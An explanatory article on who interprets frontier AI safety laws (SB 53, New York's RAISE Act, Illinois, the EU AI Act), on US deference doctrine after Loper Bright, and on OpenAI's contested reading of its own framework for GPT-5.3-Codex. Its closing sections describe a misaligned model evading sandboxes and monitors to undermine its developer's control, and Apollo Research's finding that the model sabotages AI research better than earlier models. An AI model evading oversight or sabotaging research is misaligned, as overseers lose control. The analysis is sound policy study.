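# Who interprets an AI developer's obligations when it disputes the regulator

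## What it means to have the last word on a rule

Interpretive authority is the power to settle what a rule means in a way that others must follow. Every regulated industry needs someone to hold it, because companies and regulators often read the same words differently. Until the mid-2020s, the main documents on the dangerous capabilities of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, were voluntary promises by developers. Legislators in Europe and several American states have since turned parts of those promises into legal duties, and a developer that misjudges what its duty requires can now face a lawsuit or a fine.

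Four laws matter most. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 after the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first law to make developers hire outside auditors. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties, including the audit, start a year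 later. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine their developers since 2 August 2026.

### Why the rules leave so much open

Parts of these laws set exact thresholds, and a company can usually work out whether it meets them. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU presumes "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025).

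The terms that describe danger are much looser. In California a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must do this in one of a few listed ways, such as giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Reasonable people could disagree about nearly every adjective in that definition. Information does not count if the public can already find it in "substantially similar form" somewhere other than in an AI model. If a model takes a method from a published virology paper and explains to a beginner why each attempt at it keeps failing, the statute does not settle whether the coaching counts when only the method is public.

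In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected to this sort of looseness in New York's bill, which she said imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments she negotiated set clearer numerical thresholds for which companies the law covers. But the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as California does.

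Loose definitions matter more because there is no agreed way to measure what they define. None of the three state laws names a test or a passing score, and the science of testing models for dangerous abilities is young. Testers usually give a model a stand-in task, such as answering virology exam questions or breaking into a practice network, and infer from the result how much it would help a real attacker. A poor result may mean the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers prompted it badly. A strong result is also ambiguous, because a model that answers exam questions well may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work.

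Independent testers could narrow these disagreements, but lawmakers have hesitated to require them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals. Its *Toward a Federal Framework* records that California's legislators added a duty to use outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and that New York's dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition. Illinois did impose its yearly audit, but the auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, which is different from testing the model.

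The most unusual source of uncertainty is that the state laws enforce documents the developers write themselves. Under SB 53 a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that sets out which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. The company chooses those levels, but it breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. A sentence that a company's policy staff drafted, perhaps years earlier and for a different audience, thus becomes a legal obligation for that company alone.

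There are decent reasons for this arrangement, since developers know their models best and can revise their frameworks much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Politics also played a part. CSIS found that the heavier state proposals failed while the ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. But a vague framework is hard to breach, so companies have some incentive to write one. New York's law may partly remedy this. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A New York enforcer could use that wording to challenge a framework that lacks enough detail to apply, though no court has considered the argument yet.

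### Disputes about meaning, facts and power

A developer and an authority may disagree about what a rule's words mean, whether the technical facts fit them, or whether the authority has any power over the matter.

The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, was a dispute about meaning, because the disagreement was over what a passage in OpenAI's own framework required. A dispute about facts could arise even if everyone agreed on the meaning. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and everyone accepts the company's definition of "expert-level". The company's testers conclude that the model falls short of that level, but an outside laboratory, with more time and better prompts, concludes that the model reaches it. Reading the framework more closely would not settle that disagreement.

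A dispute over whether a government had the power to impose a rule can make the other disagreements irrelevant. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or displaces, it. CSIS notes that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws. A developer could in principle admit that it ignored its framework and still win by showing that California had no power to impose the duty.

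The distinction matters in practice because courts and technical agencies have different strengths. Judges are experienced in interpreting text, but most have never run a capability test. Technical agencies generally know more about testing than about legal interpretation. The boundary is also easy to blur. Whether a model has "long-range autonomy", for example, depends partly on experiments and partly on what "long-range" means, so a company that is losing an argument about test results has good reason to recast it as an argument about definitions.

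### Five questions for any dispute

Whatever the country and the statute, the answers to five questions show who really holds the last word:

1. Who reads the rule first?
2. Who can override that reading?
3. How closely does a court review the override?
4. What must the company do meanwhile?
5. What does being wrong cost?

The developer nearly always interprets the rule first, and it acts on that first reading before any authority has spoken. This matters in AI because none of the state laws requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. In California, the developer assesses the model, decides what its framework requires, and publishes a summary of its assessments no later than the day of release. By the time an official reads the summary, the public may already be using the model.

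The power to override varies a good deal even among these similar laws. In California, the Attorney General enforces the law, but state agencies have little power to make rules under it. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and in court the Attorney General's view of a framework is just one side's argument. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, can make regulations only about which federal reporting standards count as equivalent to California's. The Department of Technology reviews some definitions every year, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. Its review covers the terms that determine who falls under the law and leaves out "catastrophic risk".

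New York created an office inside its Department of Financial Services and authorized it to adopt rules implementing the act. Those rules would bind developers, so the office could settle an ambiguity before anyone goes to court. The office is still very small and made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

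Many regulators also publish guidance, which gives their view of what a rule means but is not itself law. Companies tend to follow it anyway because it indicates when the regulator is likely to act. Some statutes protect those who rely on guidance. For example, a section of California's Corporations Code (reproduced on FindLaw), unrelated to AI, shields anyone who in good faith follows a state commissioner's written opinion, even if a court later finds the opinion invalid. SB 53 has no equivalent for frameworks and gives no official the task of issuing such opinions, so a developer that is unsure what its own framework requires cannot get an answer that would protect it.

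Courts usually have the last word on what a rule means, but the standard of review determines how much an agency's view matters. Under deference, a court accepts the agency's interpretation or at least gives it weight. The best-known American version, Chevron deference, lasted until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024. When deference is strong, the agency effectively has the last word on any reasonable reading. Under de novo review, the court decides the question itself and owes the earlier decision nothing, though the agency can still try to persuade it. The issue barely comes up in a California penalty suit, because no agency will have ruled on the framework before the judge does. Under the statute, the judge must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, but it is unclear whether that instruction extends to a document the company wrote.

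Resolving a dispute often takes years, so it matters what the company must do in the meantime. Delay favors the authority if the company has to comply with the authority's reading until a court rules. If the company can carry on as before, delay favors the company, and the model in question may be obsolete by the time of the judgment. SB 53 contains both arrangements. A court can order a developer to stop retaliating against a whistleblower, and an appeal does not suspend the order. For breaches of a framework, the act provides only a penalty, not an order to halt a release. The company can also rewrite the disputed passage during the case if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The new wording then applies to its next model.

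Being wrong about a rule costs a developer little under the state laws, at least directly. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to it and far less for the leading developers. The maximum was $10 million until late amendments reduced it, according to a California Legislature analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximums by 90 percent, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois adopted the same lower figures. The total a developer could owe in California also depends on interpretation, because SB 53 does not define how to count violations. A model that stays on the market for six months without a promised safeguard might count as one violation or a great many.

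The late amendments in California also added an exception for honest mistakes. It protects a company that makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. It does not cover the separate offense of failing to follow the framework. A developer that sincerely misreads its own framework therefore has a defense for telling the public that it complied, but not for failing to comply, although a court might impose a smaller penalty because the mistake was sincere.

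Some authorities, including many ombudsmen, can investigate a company and publish findings but cannot issue orders or fines themselves. A company that rejects such an authority's interpretation of a rule risks bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit if someone else has standing to bring one.

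## US federal courts after Loper Bright

A federal law on frontier AI would probably leave the details to an agency such as the Department of Commerce. A developer that disagreed with the agency's reading could sue, and the outcome would depend partly on how much weight a federal judge had to give that reading. Until June 2024 the judge often had to accept it. Judges now decide for themselves what a federal statute means, but the exceptions are broad enough that a single clause in the statute can change who decides. The same doctrine already covers agencies that apply old statutes to new technology, as when the Federal Trade Commission polices AI companies under a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices.

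### How Chevron deference worked

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) reading of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The EPA let states treat all the equipment at an industrial plant as one source, so a company could add a polluting unit without a new permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. An environmental group challenged that reading, and Chevron, an oil company, defended it alongside the agency.

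Lower courts soon turned the reasoning into a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, Congress's answer settled the matter. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any "permissible" reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have read the words differently. The agency could later change its reading and claim deference for the new one too.

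Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, illustrates Chevron deference with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to 3 horsepower. Nobody disputed the motors' horsepower, but manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be "small". The court ruled for the department because it found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Without Chevron, Bullock notes, the court would have asked whether the best interpretation of the statute covered those motors, and the manufacturers would have had a better chance of winning.

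### The best reading

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court Justices overruled Chevron in a dispute over who pays for observers on Atlantic herring boats. Federal rules required some of the boats to carry observers, and the National Marine Fisheries Service decided that the owners had to pay for them. The cost could reach $710 a day and cut an owner's yearly returns by up to 20 percent. The fisheries statute expressly made three other groups pay for observers but did not mention herring boats. Two appeals courts had deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding who should pay.

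The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a judge who accepts an agency's second-best reading has not decided the question. He rejected Chevron's premise that Congress, by leaving a statute ambiguous, means to let the agency resolve the ambiguity, because legislators often leave gaps by accident or never considered the problem. He added that judges could not agree on when a statute was ambiguous enough to trigger deference, so similar cases came out differently. Roberts wrote of a statutory interpretation that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible", so judges must now use every ordinary tool of interpretation to find the statute's single best meaning.

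The government defended Chevron mainly by pointing to agencies' expertise. Roberts replied that courts had interpreted technical statutes long before 1984, with the parties, outside groups and the agency itself explaining the subject to them. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan doubted that this was enough. One of her examples was whether a chain of amino acids must have a specific, defined sequence to count as a "protein" under the law on biological drugs. She thought Congress would want the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to answer that, because a dictionary could not settle it. She also asked who would write the rules for AI, a concern she had raised at oral argument.

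Much of the disagreement is over whether deciding what a technical term such as "protein" covers is a legal question. Roberts thought it was, however much chemistry a judge needs to learn. Kagan thought that when the legal materials don't settle the meaning, the remaining choice is one of policy, which a scientific agency is better placed to make. Terms such as "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon look a good deal like her "protein" example.

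### What agencies kept

*Loper Bright* ended only the deference that courts gave agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. A judge may still give an agency's interpretation weight under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the issue, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. An interpretation issued soon after the statute passed and kept ever since is especially useful. But a judge who finds the agency's argument unpersuasive can disregard it.

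Congress can also give an agency discretion over what a term means, and the best reading of such a statute is that the agency may choose the meaning. The Court cites a statute that requires nuclear companies to report any defect that might pose a "substantial safety hazard" and tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that term by regulation. Congress may instead use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", or authorize the agency to fill in the details of a scheme. In all these cases, the judge confirms that Congress delegated the authority, determines its limits, and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them.

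Deference on facts and policy also survived. Under the 1946 act, courts set aside an agency's policy choices only if they are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and its findings in formal hearings only if they lack substantial evidence. The Supreme Court distinguished such judgments from questions of law in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), when it told judges to defer heavily to an agency's choices about how much to study in an environmental review. Courts would therefore probably defer more to an agency's conclusion that an AI model passed or failed a test than to its view of what the statute required the test to measure.

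Some disputes, such as one over "long-range autonomy", mix law and fact. In the 1940s the Court deferred to the National Labor Relations Board's decision that newspaper sellers were "employees" entitled to bargain collectively. Roberts described it as a case where applying the word was "sufficiently intertwined" with finding the facts. An AI regulator would want to rely on that phrase because courts still defer to agencies on facts.

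### Rules, penalties and fair notice

Agencies have more say over the meaning of their own regulations than over the meaning of statutes. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a Vietnam veteran's claim for disability benefits depended on what the Department of Veterans Affairs meant by "relevant" records in its own regulation. The Court voted five to four to keep the doctrine of deferring to an agency's reading of its own rules. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *What Kisor Means for the Future of Auer Deference*, Roberts supplied the deciding vote out of respect for precedent. Kagan's opinion set strict conditions, however. As Courthouse News Service reported, the regulation must be "genuinely ambiguous" after a judge has tried all the standard tools of interpretation, and the reading must be the agency's official position on a subject within its expertise. It must also reflect the agency's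 considered judgment, so a theory its lawyers devised for the lawsuit does not qualify. *Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*. An agency with valid power to make rules therefore has a reason to put its reading of a statute into a regulation, since a judge may then defer to how it later interprets that regulation.

A regulator's reading of a law can also come up years later, in a suit over whether a company broke that law. McLaughlin Chiropractic, a medical practice, sued the drug distributor McKesson for sending unwanted fax advertisements. During the case, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that the federal ban did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial court considered itself bound by that order, which removed many recipients from the case. Under the Hobbs Act, anyone who wants to challenge such an order directly has 60 days to go to an appeals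 court. McKesson argued that once the 60 days have passed, the order binds trial courts. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument 6–3 in June 2025.

The Supreme Court (2025) held that when a statute provides for early review but has no provision on later enforcement suits, the trial judge in such a suit must decide independently whether the agency interpreted the law correctly. Congress can instead bar defendants from reopening such questions once enforcement begins, as it did in the Clean Air Act. The decision helps a company that missed its chance to challenge a rule, but McKesson lost the protection of an interpretation that favored it. A developer that relied on a favorable agency interpretation of a federal AI law could lose its protection against a private plaintiff in the same way, unless Congress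 added a protection for good-faith reliance like the one in California's Corporations Code.

A company that misread a rule may still escape the penalty. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), General Electric had flushed a toxic fluid out of old electrical transformers with solvent, distilled the solvent for reuse, and burned the contaminated remainder. The EPA read its regulations to require burning the solvent without distilling it first, and fined the company $25,000. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted the EPA's reading as permissible but threw out the fine. The regulations were unclear and different parts of the EPA had understood them differently, so a company acting in good faith could not have identified the requirement with "ascertainable certainty". This fair notice defense protects a company from punishment for past conduct but does not give it a right to continue that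 conduct.

The fair notice defense matters more when a regulator announces its interpretation for the first time in a penalty case, which could easily happen with a new AI statute. It would probably help less in a dispute over a company's own safety framework, as under SB 53, because the company would struggle to claim it had no notice of terms it wrote itself.

### The laboratory-test case

A dispute over medical tests shows how Loper Bright works when the agency knows far more about the subject than the judge. Many hospitals and specialist laboratories design tests that they run only on their own premises. The Congressional Research Service lists genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening among them. The FDA regulates ready-made test kits as medical devices. For decades it claimed the same power over these laboratory-developed tests but mostly chose not to use it. In May 2024 it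 issued a rule that would have ended that leniency in stages over four years, arguing that many such tests had become complex and that faulty results were harming patients.

The case depended on the meaning of "device" in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The definition covers instruments, machines, implants and other listed items, ending with "in vitro reagent, or other similar or related article", when they are for use in diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA argued that a laboratory's test is a device even though the laboratory put it together, because, like a commercial kit, it is a system of reagents and instruments that work together to diagnose disease.

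Two trade associations, the American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology, argued that a laboratory-developed test is a service in which a professional applies a method to a patient's sample and reports a result. They said the reagents and machines may be devices, but the work done with them is not an "article", which in ordinary English is a physical thing. They added that Congress had set up a separate system for supervising laboratories in 1988 and put a different agency in charge of it.

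Judge Sean Jordan of the Eastern District of Texas agreed with the laboratories on 31 March 2025. He interpreted the statute independently, as Loper Bright requires, and held that it covers tangible products, not professional services. He struck down the whole rule about five weeks before its first deadline. The FDA's evidence about dangerous tests did not help it, because the judge was deciding whether Congress had told the FDA to regulate the tests, not whether they should be regulated. Under Chevron, the agency could at least have argued that "similar or related article" was ambiguous, though a judge might still have found the text clear.

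Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025) predicted that the FDA, under a new administration, might well not appeal. The agency did not appeal, and in September 2025 it formally restored the old wording of its regulation. The laboratories had sued within weeks of the rule's publication, and the FDA had postponed the first obligations for a year, so no laboratory ever had to comply with the interpretation the court rejected. A developer facing a rule that took effect immediately would be worse off, because an agency rule stays in force during a lawsuit unless a court suspends it.

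The case is a warning for agencies that want to regulate AI under older laws. Bullock expected the end of Chevron to hinder such attempts most, because statutes written before a technology existed leave many gaps that agencies used to fill.

### The President's reading

Within the executive branch, President Trump's Executive Order 14215, signed in February 2025, makes the legal views of the President and the Attorney General controlling for all employees in their official work. No employee may present a contrary reading as the position of the United States, in a regulation, in guidance or in court, unless the President authorizes it or the Attorney General does so in writing. The order also covers agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress designed to be partly independent of the White House.

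The order does not bind judges, and after Loper Bright they have less reason to accept the executive branch's position. The order may even weaken an agency's case. The weight courts give an agency's reading under Skidmore depends on consistency and specialized experience, and a reading that the White House imposed over the objections of the agency's specialists would have little of either. Evidence of such a conflict might be hard to obtain, however, since the agency's lawyers must defend the official view.

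Developers can rely less on informal assurances from an agency's technical staff, because the staff may have to abandon their interpretation if the Attorney General disagrees, even if they understand the tests well.

### How much has changed

Lawyers and scholars disagree about how much power Loper Bright has moved from agencies to courts. Bullock, writing before the ruling, predicted "fewer and less aggressive regulations". Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, in *After Chevron* (2024), called the change significant but warned against overstating it. The Congressional Research Service, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), expected the largest effects in the lower courts, because the Supreme Court had not deferred under Chevron since 2016.

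Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, examined more than a thousand appeals court rulings from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when judges applied Chevron than when they did not. That gap probably overstates how much agencies will lose without Chevron, since judges who applied it may already have been inclined to find the agency's reading reasonable. Agencies can also win without deference. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court interpreted a gun law for itself and largely upheld the government's rule on kits for assembling untraceable weapons.

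The effect of Loper Bright depends in large part on how readily courts find that Congress delegated a choice to the agency. Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Chevron By Any Other Name* (2024) that judges would restore much of the old deference under the heading of delegation. Hundreds of statutes give agencies a general power to make rules, and if that power includes discretion over vague terms, Loper Bright mostly changed the language courts use to justify deference. But the majority refused to treat ambiguity as an implied delegation, and reading every general grant of rulemaking power to include that discretion would nearly restore the presumption the majority rejected. Coglianese and Walters, in *The Great Unsettling* (2025), compare the decision to a Rorschach test because readers find in it the future they hope for or fear.

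The premise of *Loper Bright* is also disputed. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) identifies it as the idea that every statute has a single best meaning. Judges who accept that idea may still disagree about what the meaning is, so a company operating in several regions could face different readings until the Supreme Court rules. In a summary from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024), Andrew Mergen, a Harvard environmental lawyer, similarly predicted instability for industries "that rely on clear signals from the regulators".

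Roberts thought Chevron was the greater source of instability, because it let agencies change position whenever they liked. The history of internet regulation supports him. Over two decades the FCC repeatedly switched between two classifications of broadband service, and appeals courts upheld both under the same statute. In January 2025 a federal appeals court in Ohio applied Loper Bright, chose one classification, and struck down the FCC's latest attempt to adopt the other. That classification is now harder for a new administration to change, which helps companies plan but is a drawback if the judges were wrong or the technology changes.

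### State courts follow their own rules

Loper Bright interprets a federal statute on how federal courts review federal agencies, so it does not govern how state judges read state law. California's test comes from *Yamaha Corporation of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), a dispute over tax on musical instruments that the company had given away. The tax board relied on a short summary of its lawyers' opinion. The California Supreme Court held that such summaries do not bind judges, and it distinguished between two kinds of agency statement.

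When the legislature has given an agency power to make law, a court asks only whether the agency's regulation falls within that power and is reasonably necessary to carry out the statute's purpose. When the agency is interpreting the statute, the court decides for itself and gives the agency's view whatever weight the circumstances justify. Judges consider whether the agency is better placed than they are to interpret the text, for example because the text is technical. They also consider whether the agency is probably right, for example because senior officials considered the issue carefully and have held the same view for years.

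Courts would probably give the stronger form of deference to regulations from California's Office of Emergency Services about equivalent federal standards. The state Attorney General's interpretation of "catastrophic risk" in a penalty suit would receive at most the weaker form, and an interpretation that first appeared in the complaint would have little history to support it.

### An imagined federal definition of "catastrophic risk"

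Suppose Congress required developers to notify the Department of Commerce and add safeguards before releasing any model that poses a "catastrophic risk". The department then issues a rule that a model poses such a risk if beginners using it complete a set virology task at least twice as often as beginners using only a search engine. One developer's model exceeds that threshold because it helps beginners follow a published method. The developer argues that the danger comes from the published science and that its model adds no catastrophic risk of its own.

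In one version of the statute, Congress gives the department a general power to carry out the act but does not define "catastrophic risk". A judge would look for the term's best meaning in the text, the rest of the act and perhaps its history. Under Skidmore, the judge would give the department's rule some weight, and more if the department had studied the question carefully and acted soon after the law passed. But the judge might conclude that a catastrophic risk requires some real prospect of mass casualties, and that success at one laboratory task does not establish that prospect. The department would argue that its general power lets it fill in such details. The developer might then invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of great economic and political significance.

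If the developer won, the court would probably strike down the rule for every company, as happened with the laboratory-test rule. The judge's reading would also last, because Roberts wrote that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it. The department could apply that meaning to new models, but even if models had become more capable, it could not adopt a broader definition unless Congress changed the statute.

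If the statute instead covered any model posing a "catastrophic risk, as defined by regulations which the Secretary of Commerce shall promulgate", copying the nuclear law, the judge would no longer ask whether the department had found the best definition. The word "catastrophic" would still set an outer limit, so the Secretary could not use it to regulate spam. Congress would also have to supply some guiding principle, because the Constitution does not let it delegate lawmaking power without one, though the Supreme Court has rarely found a delegation too vague. Within those limits, the department would have to explain why it chose this task and a doubling of the success rate, and answer evidence that the task is a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

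The developer's best argument would then be about the evidence for the test, where a technical agency is strongest, and the judge would review the department's answer deferentially. The department could also replace the test as the science improved, after public notice and with an explanation. A later administration could use the same flexibility to weaken the definition, and under Executive Order 14215 the President or Attorney General could decide how the department must interpret what the statute permits.

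Neither version would remove every ambiguity. The rule might leave unclear, for example, whether a biology undergraduate counts as a beginner. If the rule were valid and the department had published a considered official answer, a judge might defer to that answer under Kisor. If the department waited until it sought a penalty to say that undergraduates count, the developer would have a good argument that it lacked fair notice. It might avoid the fine but still have to count undergraduates as beginners when it tested its next model.

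## OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework under SB 53

California has had two public disputes over whether a developer broke its own safety rules, both involving OpenAI. The accusations came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety commitments but has no power to enforce them. The first, in February 2026, was about one line in a table of safeguards, and the second, in September, was about whether OpenAI had to publish certain risk ratings. OpenAI replied each time that it was confident it had complied.

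### The duties and the penalty

SB 53 defines a framework as the documented "technical and organizational protocols" that a developer uses to manage catastrophic risk. A large developer must publish its framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year.

The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to satisfy the framework. The developer can include all this in a system card, the document usually released with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. It also sends the Office of Emergency Services a separate, confidential summary of risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

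A developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The good-faith exception applies only to these two prohibitions.

Under SB 53, an AI developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a banned statement, failing to report a safety incident, or failing to follow its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue.

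### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set the rules for such a release. It tracks three kinds of dangerous ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), each with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

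OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In the most realistic test, a set of simulated networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI regarded strong results on these tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It therefore said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but was treating it as High because it could not rule that out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less guarded, saying in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the model "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". His statement would have made it awkward for OpenAI to argue that the rating was only a precaution and that none of the safeguards attached to it were mandatory.

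The dispute was about one of those safeguards. The framework's main table lists each capability, the risk it creates, and "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". For High cyber capability, one of these guidelines requires safeguards of a High standard "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The worry is that a model with strong hacking skills, used widely inside OpenAI, could disable the systems meant to control it.

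That entry does not mention autonomy; the condition appears one column to the left, in the description of the risks. There, OpenAI wrote that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get past the company's sandboxes and monitors could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. In the framework, long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient to complete something as serious as a cyberattack.

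In a note in the system card, OpenAI applied that condition to the safeguards. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High model needed the safeguards. It said the intended meaning was that they are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Because it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, it concluded that the safeguards were not required.

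The Midas Project thought the High rating was enough on its own. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with him, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in the Midas Project's newsletter.

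### Which reading fits the text better

OpenAI's reading has some support in the document. The last column lists "risk-specific" safeguards, so each can naturally be read as addressing a risk in the column beside it. The misalignment safeguards clearly address the second risk, which arises only with long-range autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI explains that it selects safeguards by first identifying how the harm could plausibly occur. By that method, a model without autonomy would not need a safeguard against a harm that requires it.

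But the entry itself has a condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", and the entry above it has another, "for external deployment". The column therefore includes explicit limits on its requirements, but none that restricts this one to autonomous models.

Appendix C.2, which the entry cites, is stronger evidence against OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI could support with evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat requires. On OpenAI's reading, this claim would have almost no use, because High cyber capability is the only threshold in the main table that calls for misalignment safeguards, and a model without autonomy would never need them.

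A second table in the framework supports both sides. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that it will require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked category. The critics can point out that this sentence sets no other condition. OpenAI can answer that the sentence covers only models with long-range autonomy, because it appears in that row, and that the column lists only a "potential response".

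On the text alone the critics have the better argument, mainly because of the appendix. A judge could still find the framework unclear.

### Testing for long-range autonomy

The two readings also differ over the burden of proof. If the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI could have satisfied them by showing that the model lacked autonomy, but it would have needed evaluations to do so. Under OpenAI's reading, having no evidence of long-range autonomy was enough.

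OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not establish this, because its previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

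The other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated networks, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation watched the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a benchmark run by Irregular, an outside security company, and it failed OpenAI's hardest exercise in evading defenses. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to do harm. However, Apollo's tasks were short and the model was instructed to commit the sabotage, so the results provide little evidence about whether it could sustain a long operation of its own.

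OpenAI applied the High safeguards for cyber ability because it could not rule that capability out, but it left out the misalignment safeguards because it had not found the autonomy capability. The looser standard for autonomy is hard to justify because the tests there were weaker.

OpenAI could not easily argue that it had met the disputed standard. It monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that such monitoring does not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal deployment would require.

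### Who decided, and what followed

OpenAI's own managers were the first to interpret the framework. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, though a board committee can review it and the board can reverse it. The people who settled what the safeguard rule meant therefore answered to the people who wanted to release the model, as compliance staff do in most companies.

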